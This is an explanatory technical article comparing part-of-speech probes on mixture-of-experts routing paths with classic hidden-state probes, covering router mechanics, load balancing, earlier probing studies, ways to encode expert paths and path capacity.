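# Predicting part-of-speech tags from expert routing paths, compared with probing hidden states

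## Part-of-speech tags, hidden states and expert routers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model has many small sub-networks, called experts, in most of its layers. In each of these layers, a router picks a few experts to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Can we predict a token's part of speech, such as noun or verb, knowing only which experts processed it? If so, what would that show about the grammar the model has learned?

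Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested whether expert routing paths predict part-of-speech tags in six models with public weights. They used a probe, a classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal signals while the model itself stays fixed. Older probes mostly used the hidden state, the long vector of numbers that represents a token inside the network, which is a far larger input than a list of experts.

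### Part-of-speech tags

A part of speech is the grammatical category of a word in its sentence. "Record" is a noun in "she broke the record" and a verb in "they record the concert". Course slides from the University of Washington list "record" among the words that a text-to-speech system must tag to pronounce correctly, since the noun and the verb sound different. Meaning is an unreliable guide to the category. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a word's part of speech by its grammatical relations to neighbouring words and the affixes it takes. For example, the noun "record" can follow "the", and the verb can take "-ing".

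Annotators mark a word's part of speech with a tag, and schemes differ in how finely they divide the categories. Much work on English uses the tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words of American English described in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993). Its core set has 36 tags, six of them for verb forms. Universal Dependencies (UD) is coarser. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) presents it as an open community effort to annotate many languages consistently, so its categories cannot follow the details of English verb endings. UD's *Universal POS tags* lists 17 tags: six for open classes such as nouns and verbs, which readily gain new members, eight for closed classes such as pronouns and determiners, and three for punctuation, symbols and everything else.

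| Phrase | Penn Treebank tag | UD tag |
|---|---|---|
| she broke the *record* | NN (singular noun) | NOUN |
| a box of old *records* | NNS (plural noun) | NOUN |
| they *record* the concert | VBP (present tense) | VERB |
| he *records* every show | VBZ (present, third person singular) | VERB |
| they *recorded* it yesterday | VBD (past tense) | VERB |
| they have *recorded* it | VBN (past participle) | VERB |

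Antoine and colleagues started from text with Penn tags and converted them to Universal Dependencies (UD) tags using the UD project's published table, *Tagset en::penn*. The table maps each tag without using the rest of the sentence, and it carries a disclaimer that some tags need context. The conversion therefore loses two UD categories, auxiliary verbs and subordinating conjunctions, leaving 15. "Can" in "they can record it" becomes a VERB, and "because" becomes a preposition. For its English treebank, UD uses a script that takes syntax into account and recovers both categories. The loss is small, but the experiment doesn't measure whether a probe can tell an auxiliary from a main verb.

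A tagger needs context to choose between tags when a word can take more than one. Jurafsky and Martin report that 85 to 86% of the distinct words in two standard corpora have only one tag, but the ambiguous words are common and make up 55 to 67% of running text. Those counts use a fine set of 45 tags. UD merges some of these tags ("recorded" is VERB whether it is a past tense or a participle), so the ambiguous share must be lower.

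Even an ambiguous word usually has one dominant tag. Jurafsky and Martin report that assigning every word its most frequent tag, regardless of the sentence, gets about 92% of the tags right on *Wall Street Journal* text. This is the word-form baseline. The best taggers, and people, reach about 97%. A probe that scores 90% may therefore have found little more than the identity of the word.

### Tokens and hidden states

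Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Kimi K3, a large open model from July 2026, has about 160,000 entries, according to its model card. Common words usually have their own entry, and the software splits rarer words into pieces that have entries. In an example from the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" stays whole, while "bestest" is split.

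Part-of-speech tags belong to words, but a tokenizer can split a word into several tokens, so tagging each token requires a convention. Antoine and colleagues give each token the tag of the whole word it comes from. For example, "humanities" splits into "human" and "ities", and both are tagged NOUN. This convention is reasonable but produces some odd labels. "Human" on its own could be an adjective, and because these models work from left to right, they process "human" without information about "ities".

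A token enters the network as a vector from a lookup table. "Record" the noun and "record" the verb, spelled the same, start from the same vector. From there on the vector is the token's hidden state, and each layer updates it by adding something to it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the two additions of a standard layer as

H = X + Attention(LN(X))

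Y = H + FFN(LN(H))

where X is the hidden state on entry, Y the hidden state on exit, and LN a normalisation that rescales the vector. FFN is a feed-forward network, a small network that transforms one vector into another. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe the hidden state as a stream that runs through the model. Attention brings information from the streams of other tokens into it, while the feed-forward network works on one token at a time.

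Only attention, then, can make the hidden states of the noun and the verb differ. In "they record the concert" it can bring in "they", and in "she broke the record" it can bring in "the". But nothing precedes "Record" in "Record the meeting" or "Record labels lost money", so its hidden state is identical in both texts at every layer. The annotator, who read the whole sentence, tagged the first as a verb and the second as a noun, but no probe on that token could tell them apart, however good the model.

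Some of the newest models no longer keep a single running sum of layer outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models whose stream is four vectors wide, though each layer still receives one vector of the ordinary size, mixed from the four. Kimi K3 retrieves selected outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them all up, as older designs do (Kimi, 2026). Anyone who probes hidden states in such models has to decide which vector to use.

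### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and puts a router in front of them.

1. The router multiplies the normalised hidden state h by a learned matrix W that has one row per expert. The result, g = Wh, holds one score for each expert. These scores are the router logits.
2. A softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ).
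3. The router selects the k experts with the highest values. The others do no work for this token, and this is where the model saves computation.
4. Each selected expert Eᵢ processes h. The layer multiplies each output by its pᵢ and sums them, y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(h), and adds y to the hidden state.

Many implementations rescale the selected experts' values to sum to one. The model in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), which selects two experts out of 16, does this.

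Suppose a layer small enough to compute by hand has four experts, k = 2 and hidden states of three numbers. The verb "record" enters it with hidden state h = (1, 2, −1).

| Expert | Row of W | Logit | After softmax | Rescaled over the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | not selected |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | not selected |

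Each logit is the dot product of the expert's row and h; for expert 3 that is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The router selects experts 2 and 3. If expert 2 outputs (1, 0, 2) and expert 3 outputs (0, 4, −2), the weighted sum is (0.73, 1.08, 0.92). Ignoring normalisation, the hidden state becomes (1.73, 3.08, −0.08).

Suppose the noun "record" reaches the same layer with h = (2, 0.5, 0). Its logits are 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 0, so the router selects experts 3 and 1. The noun and the verb share only one of their two experts, so an observer who sees only the selections at this layer could tell them apart. Expert numbers are just labels within a layer, so expert 3 here is unrelated to expert 3 in the next layer. A token's routing path is the sequence of its expert selections across all layers.

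Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the logits alone determine which experts the router selects. DeepSeek-V4 replaces softmax with another increasing function, which also preserves their order.

Top-k routing of this kind goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017). Mixtures of experts were already more than two decades old, but earlier ones mostly ran every expert on every input. Shazeer and colleagues placed their layer between two recurrent layers, the dominant design for language before the transformer, and their language models activated 4 experts out of as many as 4,096. They also added random noise to the logits before selecting experts. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces later developments. GShard brought top-2 routing to a transformer with 600 billion parameters,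 Switch Transformer reduced k to one, and Mixtral, which uses two experts out of eight, made the design practical in an openly available language model.

The six models that Antoine and colleagues studied have between 8 and 64 routed experts per layer, and newer models have more. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 384 for its larger model, with 6 active per token, and *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 896, with 16 active. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

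Some MoE layers have no learned router. In the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed hash function assigns experts based only on the token ID, so it sends "record" to the same experts in every sentence. The experts selected in those layers can reveal the word, and therefore its usual tag, but not whether it is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

### Shared experts and load balancing

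Many models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one per MoE layer and Kimi K3 has two. The layer adds their output to that of the selected experts. A shared expert may contribute a lot to how the model handles grammar, but a probe on routing can leave it out without losing information, because every token passes through it.

Training also interferes with the router's choices. Shazeer and colleagues found that, without intervention, a router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. The imbalance grows because the experts that receive more tokens train faster, become more useful, and so receive still more. To counter this, they added a penalty during training. They sum each expert's routing weights over a batch of tokens, and the penalty grows with the square of the coefficient of variation of these sums (their standard deviation divided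 by their mean). With four experts, the squared coefficient is 0 if each has a sum of 10, and 1 if two have sums of 20 and the others have 0. A second penalty evens out the number of tokens each expert receives, because an expert could reach its share of the weight with a few heavily weighted tokens.

Newer models often balance the load across experts in other ways. *DeepSeek-V4* relies mainly on a bias, a number added to an expert's score only when selecting experts. Training raises the bias in steps of 0.001 for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it in the same steps for those that receive too many. A small penalty also discourages extreme imbalance within a single sequence. The bias can change which experts are selected even when the logits stay the same. Kimi K3 sets its allocation from the quantiles of the router's scores.

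Load balancing limits how closely individual experts can match parts of speech. Nouns make up 18% of the tokens in Antoine and colleagues' sample of English. If a layer with 384 experts distributed such text perfectly evenly, the nouns would fill the capacity of 69 experts, so no single expert could handle them all. Common categories have to be spread across many experts, so any information that routing reveals about them lies in groups and combinations of experts.

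The load-balancing penalty may also change what the router responds to. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the penalty makes the router ignore any direction that all hidden states have in common, since a shared direction would push every token towards the same experts. They observed this effect in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, but not in Trinity-Mini, which was balanced without one. This is consistent with the proof, but the two models differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence that the penalty is the cause. Ignoring a shared direction should not make parts of speech harder to predict, because what all tokens have in common cannot distinguish nouns from verbs.

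Developers divide the network into experts for efficiency and do not assign the experts subjects. The experts and the router start untrained and learn together by predicting text. (A separate line of research does train experts on chosen domains and combines them afterwards.) The experts still specialise to some extent. Shazeer and colleagues noted that theirs specialised by syntax and meaning. Wang and colleagues trace such patterns to the hidden states. The router is a linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar logits and tend to go to the same experts, though tokens with quite different hidden states can also share experts. If a learned router sends verbs and nouns to different experts, the hidden states it receives for them must already differ.

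## How Shi et al. (2016) read syntax from hidden states

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, asked whether a system that learns only to translate English also learns English grammar. "String-based" means that the system trains on plain sentences and their translations, without tags or parse trees. Antoine and colleagues cite this study as an example of the probing methods that inspired their use of routers.

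### The translation systems and the probe

Shi and colleagues trained one system to translate English into French and another to translate it into German. Each system has an encoder, which turns the English sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which generates the translation from them. Both are LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that processes a sentence one word at a time. Each LSTM has two layers, and each layer has a cell state, a vector of 1,000 numbers that serves as its memory and changes after every word. The cell state serves the same role as the hidden state in a transformer.

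Shi and colleagues left attention out of the systems so that the encoder's final state would have to summarise the whole sentence. The state after any earlier word depends only on that word and the ones before it, as in today's left-to-right language models.

The researchers then froze the encoder's weights, ran new sentences through it, and trained probes to predict five grammatical labels from the cell states. The table shows the labels for "They recorded the concert".

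| Label | Example | Classes | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of the sentence | active | 2 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tense of the sentence | past | 2 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Top-level structure of the sentence | noun phrase + verb phrase | 20 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Part of speech of each word | "concert": NN | 45 | 87,366 | 9,317 |
| Smallest phrase around each word | "concert": noun phrase | 24 | 81,292 | 8,706 |

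The probe's input is the cell state after the last word for the three sentence-level labels, and the cell state immediately after the labeled word for the two word-level labels. Shi and colleagues probed the lower and upper layers separately.

The probe is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. For a tag t and a cell state c, it computes

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wₜ · c + bₜ)))

where wₜ is a list of 1,000 learned weights and bₜ a learned constant. With more than two classes, the researchers trained one such classifier per class, each to separate that class from all the others. For parts of speech this gives 45 classifiers with about 45,000 learned numbers in total. Since each classifier only computes a weighted sum, it can find a tag only if the tag corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of cell states.

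### What the comparison models add

The probe of the English-to-French system correctly identified voice in 92.8% of the test sentences. Most English sentences are active, so always answering "active" would be right 82.8% of the time. The probe makes less than half as many errors as that. But we can't tell from this alone whether the grammatical information comes from learning to translate, since any network that stores the sentence might give the same result.

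To find out, Shi and colleagues trained an auto-encoder, a network with the same architecture that learns to reproduce its English input. The probe of the auto-encoder predicted voice with 82.7% accuracy, no better than always answering "active". The probe was also the same, so the ten-point difference must come largely from what each network learned to produce.

The auto-encoder served as a lower bound for all the experiments, as did a second one trained to reproduce English sentences with their words scrambled. The researchers set an upper bound by training a network of the same design to output parse trees, written as strings of brackets and labels. It learned from about 162,000 sentences with trees from published treebanks and another 8 million that an existing parser had analysed. This network has to learn syntax, so its scores indicate how high scores can go when syntax is the whole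 task.

The auto-encoder's vector contains information about the sentence's voice despite its low score. The auto-encoder reproduces its input with a BLEU score of 89 (BLEU measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100), and the voice can be worked out from the recovered sentence. Shi and colleagues point out that one could recover the sentence with the auto-encoder's own decoder and then run a parser on it. But the information isn't in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, so the comparison measures only how accessible the grammar is, not whether the vector contains it.

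### Layers and single units

On voice and tense, the translation systems and the parser reached about 95%, while both auto-encoders stayed near the majority-class baseline. On top-level structure, part of speech and smallest phrase, all five networks beat that baseline, but the translation systems scored far higher than the auto-encoders. The choice of French or German as the target language made little difference to these results, although the German system translated much worse (a BLEU score of 12.6 against 24.6).

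Part of speech and smallest phrase were easier to predict from the lower layer, while the sentence labels, especially tense, were easier to predict from the upper layer. Shi and colleagues concluded that local features stay in the lower layer and that more global, abstract ones tend to be stored in the upper layer. Two layers give only a coarse picture, but much of the later work took up the question it raised.

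Shi et al. also tested how many of the 1,000 units a probe needs. They trained the probe on all of them, discarded the units with the smallest weights, retrained, and repeated this until ten were left. For voice and tense, ten units did almost as well as 1,000. For part of speech in the translation systems, ten units did much worse. Part of this gap is expected, because ten units have to separate 45 tags instead of two classes. But in the parser's lower layer, cutting to ten units lost much less accuracy on the same 45 tags. A network trained on syntax therefore seems to concentrate part-of-speech information in fewer units than a network trained on translation does.

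### Recovering whole parse trees

Labels for single words do not show how much of a sentence's structure the encoder keeps. To measure this, Shi and colleagues froze each trained encoder's weights and trained a new decoder to produce the sentence's full parse tree from the encoder's final state. They scored the trees with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the decoder found.

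| What the encoder first learned to produce | Trees that could be scored (of 2,416) | F1 on those trees | Tagging accuracy on 569 shared sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled English | 818 | 46.64 | 54.32% |
| English | 796 | 59.35 | 68.03% |
| German | 974 | 80.34 | 85.30% |
| French | 1,093 | 79.27 | 87.09% |
| Parse trees | 2,362 | 89.61 | 96.00% |

Many of the trees had the wrong number of words, so the scoring software rejected them. Shi and colleagues therefore compared all five encoders on the 569 sentences for which every encoder gave a usable tree. These are easy sentences, averaging 12.5 words against 23.5 in the full test set, so the tagging accuracies would probably be lower on ordinary text. But this bias affects all five encoders, and it is too small to account for the gap of 17 to 19 points between the translation encoders and the plain auto-encoder.

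The 87% is lower than the word-form baseline of about 92%, but the baseline is given every word. The decoder has to rebuild the sequence of tags from the final state alone, so some of its errors come from lost information about the words. The figure measures what survives in a summary of the sentence, so it can't be compared with the accuracy of a probe that gets a separate vector for each word.

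Shi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the absolute scores. The new decoder is a large non-linear network trained on millions of trees, so some of the accuracy comes from the decoder itself. They rely on comparisons instead. A score above the auto-encoders' indicates that the encoder learned syntax, and a score below the parser's indicates that it lost some syntactic information.

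The tagging accuracy of 87% also understates the damage that wrong tags do. In one example, the decoder tagged "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, and the whole prepositional phrase disappeared from the tree. On the shared sentences, the French encoder's trees had almost one bracket error of this kind per sentence, more than 16 times the parser's rate of 0.057. For the other common types of error, the French encoder's rate was less than three times the parser's.

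### Later probes of translation models

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) applied the method to languages with richer word forms than English. They used translation systems with attention and a probe with one hidden layer. The probe usually predicted parts of speech most accurately from the first encoder layer. For German, accuracy was 91.1% on the word vectors that enter the encoder, 93.6% after the first layer and 93.5% after the second. For French, the figures were 92.1%, 95.1% and 94.6%. Czech was an exception when the system built its word vectors from characters, with the second layer giving the best accuracy. Adding a second layer also improved translation, even though tags were usually easiest to predict from the first.

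The auto-encoder again did worse, scoring 89.3% with its German states, against 93.5% for the system that translated into English. These German, French and Czech figures use tags from automatic taggers. On German text tagged by human annotators, the translation system scored 87.7%, though that text also came from a different source.

In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) note that earlier studies, including that of Shi and colleagues, compared their part-of-speech probes with the single most common tag in the corpus. That baseline tags every word as a singular noun, so it is very easy to beat. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues instead used the word-form baseline, which reached 91.95% on their Penn Treebank test set. Their translation systems had four encoder layers and translated from English.

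| Encoder layer | English to French | English to Chinese | English to English (auto-encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 87.9% | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 86.9% |

Above layer 0, the probes of the translation systems only matched the baseline, while a network trained directly on tagging reached 95.55%. The preference for lower layers also looks weaker here than in the two-layer systems. Accuracy peaked in layer 1 when the target language was Arabic, Russian or Chinese, but in layer 4 when it was French or Spanish, and most differences among the layers above layer 0 were under one percentage point.

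The hidden states hold information beyond the word itself. At layer 0 the vector depends only on the word, and the probe scores four points below the baseline because it has to learn from examples which vectors belong to which tag, while the baseline looks each word up. Passing the vectors through one layer, which brings in the preceding words, recovers those four points. A probe can therefore match the baseline's accuracy while missing the usual tag of some words and tagging some unusual uses correctly. A second task uses 66 semantic tags, which separate, for example, the "herself" of "Sarah bought herself a book" from that of "Sarah herself bought a book". On this task, probes on the same hidden states reached 87 to 88%, compared with 82% for the word-form baseline.

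Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, found much the same with six target languages. Probes of the deepest encoder layer scored slightly below the word-form baseline on parts of speech. They scored above it on larger units, such as the phrase around a word and the phrase around that phrase, for every target language except English, where the model was an auto-encoder. These larger units depend more on the sentence and less on the word, so the word form is less useful for predicting them. Parts of speech, which routing studies have adopted as labels, are therefore among the harder labels to use for showing that a model has learned syntax.

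### Probes of transformer language models

When transformers replaced LSTMs, researchers had many more layers to compare. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT, a transformer that uses the words on both sides of each token. They trained a series of probes, the first with only the word vectors as input, the next with layer 1 as well, and so on up to layer 24. If Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, the average depth at which a label becomes predictable is

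expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over layers 1 and up.

Suppose layer 1 adds four points, layer 2 adds two, layer 3 adds none and layer 4 adds two. The expected layer is then (4 + 4 + 0 + 8) / 8 = 2.

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran its processing steps in the same order, hence the paper's title. But the formula leaves out everything that can already be predicted from the word vectors, and Tenney and colleagues report that 89% of part-of-speech tags are correct at that stage. The early position of parts of speech therefore describes only the other 11%.

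In some of those cases the tag changed late. For a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun. At later layers, they labelled "china today" as the name of a television network and "today" as a proper noun. Tenney and colleagues also let a probe learn how much weight to give each layer. For many tasks the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. So a label can first become predictable well below the layers that a probe relies on when it can use every layer.

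More recent studies of larger models find grammatical information in almost every layer. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, with linear classifiers. They predicted the inflection of nouns, verbs and adjectives (plural or past tense, for example), which the Penn tags mark and the UD tags don't. They also predicted the base word, such as "walk" for "walked". The results for Llama-3-8B on English were as follows.

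| Depth in the network | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 91.2% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Base word | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |

Inflection becomes easier to predict within the first quarter of the network and stays so, while the base word becomes harder to predict. The contrast is sharper in BERT Base, where inflection is at 95.1% in the last layer but the base word has dropped from 85.8% to 50.7%. The probe for inflection evidently does not need to identify the word first. Li and Subramani acknowledge, though, that there are far more base words than inflections, so the two tasks also differ in difficulty. They also cite Niu and colleagues (2022), who re-examined the evidence for an orderly sequence of layers in BERT and argued that depth alone does not explain it.

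In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) predicted the 17 UD tags in English text, the closest match to the task that Antoine and colleagues set for routing paths. In Llama-3-8B, a probe of the word vectors reached 88% and a probe of layer 30, near the output, reached 92%. This four-point gain is about the same as in the much smaller LSTM translation systems of 2018, though the texts and tag sets differ. When a word splits into several tokens, Bondielli and colleagues use the first, which may lower the score because the model processes that token without the rest of the word. Li and Subramani use the last token.

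Bondielli and colleagues mainly studied how the model stores the tags. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of about 131,000. They could predict the tags with 87% accuracy from 498 features, compared with 88% from the full set, but no single feature stood for "noun" or "verb". When they replaced half of the 498 with random features, accuracy fell to 69%. This fits what Shi and colleagues found with their ten units, that a network not trained on syntax spreads parts of speech over many units, though still a small part of those available. Accuracy with the selected features hardly changed with depth, at 87% in layer 2, 88% in layer 15 and 87% in layer 30.

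Neither of these two studies includes a mixture-of-experts model. If hidden states in such models are similar to those in the models studied, the router in almost every layer receives a vector from which a linear map could predict the part of speech fairly well. The router is also a linear map, but its training doesn't directly favour separating nouns from verbs.

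## What a routing path is and how to encode it for a classifier

To define a token's routing path exactly, suppose a model has L mixture-of-experts layers with n experts each, and its routers select k of them for every token. The path is

P = (S₁, S₂, …, S_L)

where each S is a set of k different expert numbers between 1 and n. L counts only the layers that have a router, and the sets leave out shared experts.

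Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts in each of its 32 layers. Antoine and colleagues illustrate this kind of routing with the token "human" from "humanities", whose path they write as

(1, 4), (8, 3), …, (1, 2)

Experts 1 and 4 process the token in the first layer, experts 8 and 3 in the second, and experts 1 and 2 in the last. For Mixtral, the full list has 32 × 2 = 64 small whole numbers. A hidden state is far larger. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) studies six models whose hidden states have between 1,536 and 4,096 real-valued coordinates, and every layer produces a new hidden state.

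The pair (8, 3) is not in numerical order, so the list probably puts the expert with the higher score first. The definition above ignores that order. It follows *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, in which Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained networks to recover text from routing paths.

### Other records of the same routing

Researchers also represent routing in other forms, which keep either more or less of the router's output. The table shows these forms for the verb "record" and the noun "record" in the earlier example layer, which has four experts and k = 2.

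| What the researcher records | Verb | Noun |
|---|---|---|
| Router logits | 0, 2, 1, −1 | 2, 0.5, 2.5, 0 |
| Gate weights (logits after softmax) | 0.09, 0.64, 0.24, 0.03 | 0.33, 0.07, 0.55, 0.05 |
| Selected experts (one step of the path) | {2, 3} | {1, 3} |
| Top-1 expert | 2 | 3 |
| Usage shares over both tokens | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0 | the same |

Gate weights keep all the information in the logits except a common shift, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the weights unchanged, as *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes. The set of selected experts keeps much less of it. The set {2, 3} doesn't show that the router gave expert 2 almost three times the weight of expert 3, or how close expert 1 came to replacing expert 3. In models that balance the load with a bias, such as DeepSeek-V4, researchers have to record the path after the router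 adds the bias.

In *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model for Free*, Li and Zhou (2024) joined the gate weights of all experts at all layers into one vector. For OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, this vector has 1,024 numbers. They used the vector from a text's last token to represent the whole text.

Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, also described OLMoE's routing with 1,024 numbers, but each is the share of a layer's selections that went to a particular expert over a whole prompt. A classifier given only these shares could distinguish prompts about code, mathematics, stories and facts with 92.5% accuracy on a set of 80 prompts. The shares can't be used to tag individual words because they combine the routing of all the words in a prompt.

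Papers define "path" differently. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) define a path by the top-1 expert at each layer, although their main models use four experts per token. Ye and colleagues also follow the top-1 expert, and some of their analyses cover only nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. A top-1 path is shorter than one that lists every selected expert, but it leaves out the other experts that processed the token. Antoine and colleagues trained probes on both kinds of path.

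### Three ways to encode a path

A classifier needs numbers as input, and it seems we could use the expert numbers directly. The table compares this option with two others for the first layer of the "human" example, where the router selected experts 1 and 4.

| Encoding | Input for this layer | Length for all of Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Raw expert numbers | 1, 4 | 64 |
| Multi-hot vector | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 256 |
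| Learned embeddings | v₁ + v₄, where each v is a learned vector of d numbers | 32 × d |

The multi-hot vector extends standard one-hot encoding, which scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data* defines as turning a category with n possible values into n binary columns, exactly one of which contains a 1. In the multi-hot vector, each layer's block of columns contains k ones because the router selects k experts.

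Antoine and colleagues appear to have encoded the path as raw expert numbers. They describe the probe's input as the flattened list of chosen experts, with a length of 64 for Mixtral, whereas a multi-hot vector would have 256 entries.

Raw expert numbers are a problem because a classifier does arithmetic on them. Inria's *Encoding of categorical variables*, part of a machine learning course, warns that integer codes make a model treat the categories as ordered. A linear probe multiplies the expert number by a weight, so the effect of expert 5 is always halfway between the effects of experts 4 and 6. The experts have no such order in the model, and expert 5 may process commas while experts 4 and 6 process verbs.

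The numbering of experts is also arbitrary. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that permuting a layer's experts, together with their rows in the router, leaves the layer's output unchanged, except where scores tie. A layer with eight experts therefore has 8! = 40,320 equivalent numberings, and Mixtral's 32 layers together have about 10¹⁴⁷. All these versions produce the same text, but a probe that uses raw expert numbers would receive different input from each.

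### A toy example with three experts

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A layer has three experts and selects one per token. Of 300 tokens, 100 nouns go to expert 1, 100 verbs go to expert 2, and the other 100 nouns go to expert 3. Someone then swaps the numbers of experts 2 and 3, along with their rows in the router.

| Tokens | Raw number before | Raw number after | One-hot before | One-hot after |
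|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nouns | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 100 verbs | 2 | 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 100 other nouns | 3 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

A logistic regression on the raw number x has a single weight w, so its probability for "noun" can only rise with x, fall with x or stay level. Before the swap, perfect accuracy would require the probability to be high at 1, low at 2 and high again at 3, which is impossible. The best fit has w = 0, so the probe always answers "noun" and gets 67% right. After the swap, a cut-off between 2 and 3 gets 100% right. The swap raises accuracy by 33 percentage points without changing what the model computes.

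With one-hot vectors, the probe separates the nouns from the verbs perfectly both before the swap, with weights of (1, −1, 1), and after it, with weights of (1, 1, −1). In general, renumbering doesn't change the predictions a linear probe can make from one-hot vectors, because it only reorders the columns, and reordering the weights in the same way gives the same predictions.

A non-linear probe can partly overcome this problem. Two hidden units that compute max(0, x − 2) and max(0, 2 − x) add up to 1 for experts 1 and 3 and to 0 for expert 2, which solves the original version. But the more experts a layer has, the more often the function may have to change direction, possibly dozens of times for a single column with 64 experts in arbitrary order. Antoine and colleagues used scikit-learn's neural network at its default size, and its single hidden layer of 100 units has to handle all the columns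 at once. Their accuracies may therefore understate how much the paths reveal about parts of speech. Decision trees avoid the problem by cutting the range of numbers into as many pieces as they need, and according to Inria's course, a misleading order does not affect them.

Raw lists have another weakness when k is greater than one. Suppose a router selects experts 2 and 7 for one token and experts 7 and 8 for another. If each list is in numerical order, expert 7 appears in the second column for one token and the first column for the other, so the probe has to learn what expert 7 means separately for each column. A multi-hot vector avoids this problem because each expert has its own column.

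### When learned embeddings help

A learned embedding gives each expert at each layer its own vector, and training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the probe. Guo and Berkhahn (2016), in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, applied the idea to tabular data. Training placed categories with similar effects close together, and they report that this helped the network generalise when data were sparse. In a path probe, two experts that mostly process verbs could end up with similar vectors, so what the probe learns from one would carry over to the other.

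Embedding the experts as vectors helps a linear probe only a little. If m is the multi-hot vector and the columns of a matrix E are the experts' vectors, adding up the selected vectors gives Em. A linear classifier W then computes WEm, and WE is itself a matrix of weights on m. The embedding can limit the number of weights the probe has to learn, but the probe can't represent any function that a linear probe on multi-hot vectors couldn't.

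Nuriyev and Kulp combined the two approaches. For gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, they encoded each layer as 32 binary entries, with ones marking the selected experts. A small neural network for each layer then turned these entries into a learned vector, and the main decoder received the vectors from all 24 layers together. Because the small network is non-linear, its response to a combination of experts, such as 3 and 17, can differ from the sum of its responses to each. This suits models in which load balancing spreads common parts of speech over many experts.

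Multi-hot vectors are the natural choice for a comparison with linear probes of hidden states, since they impose no order on the experts and the classifier can also be linear. They can be long, though. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, so its multi-hot path has 6,144 entries, three times the 2,048 in its hidden state. Only 384 of those entries are nonzero, so the length greatly overstates how much information the path can hold.

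### How much a path can hold

The capacity of a path is easy to calculate. A layer that selects k of n experts has (n choose k) possible outcomes, where

(n choose k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

Telling N outcomes apart takes log₂ N bits, so L layers can hold at most

capacity = L × log₂ (n choose k)

Mixtral has 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible expert pairs at each layer, which is 4.8 bits per layer and about 154 bits over 32 layers.

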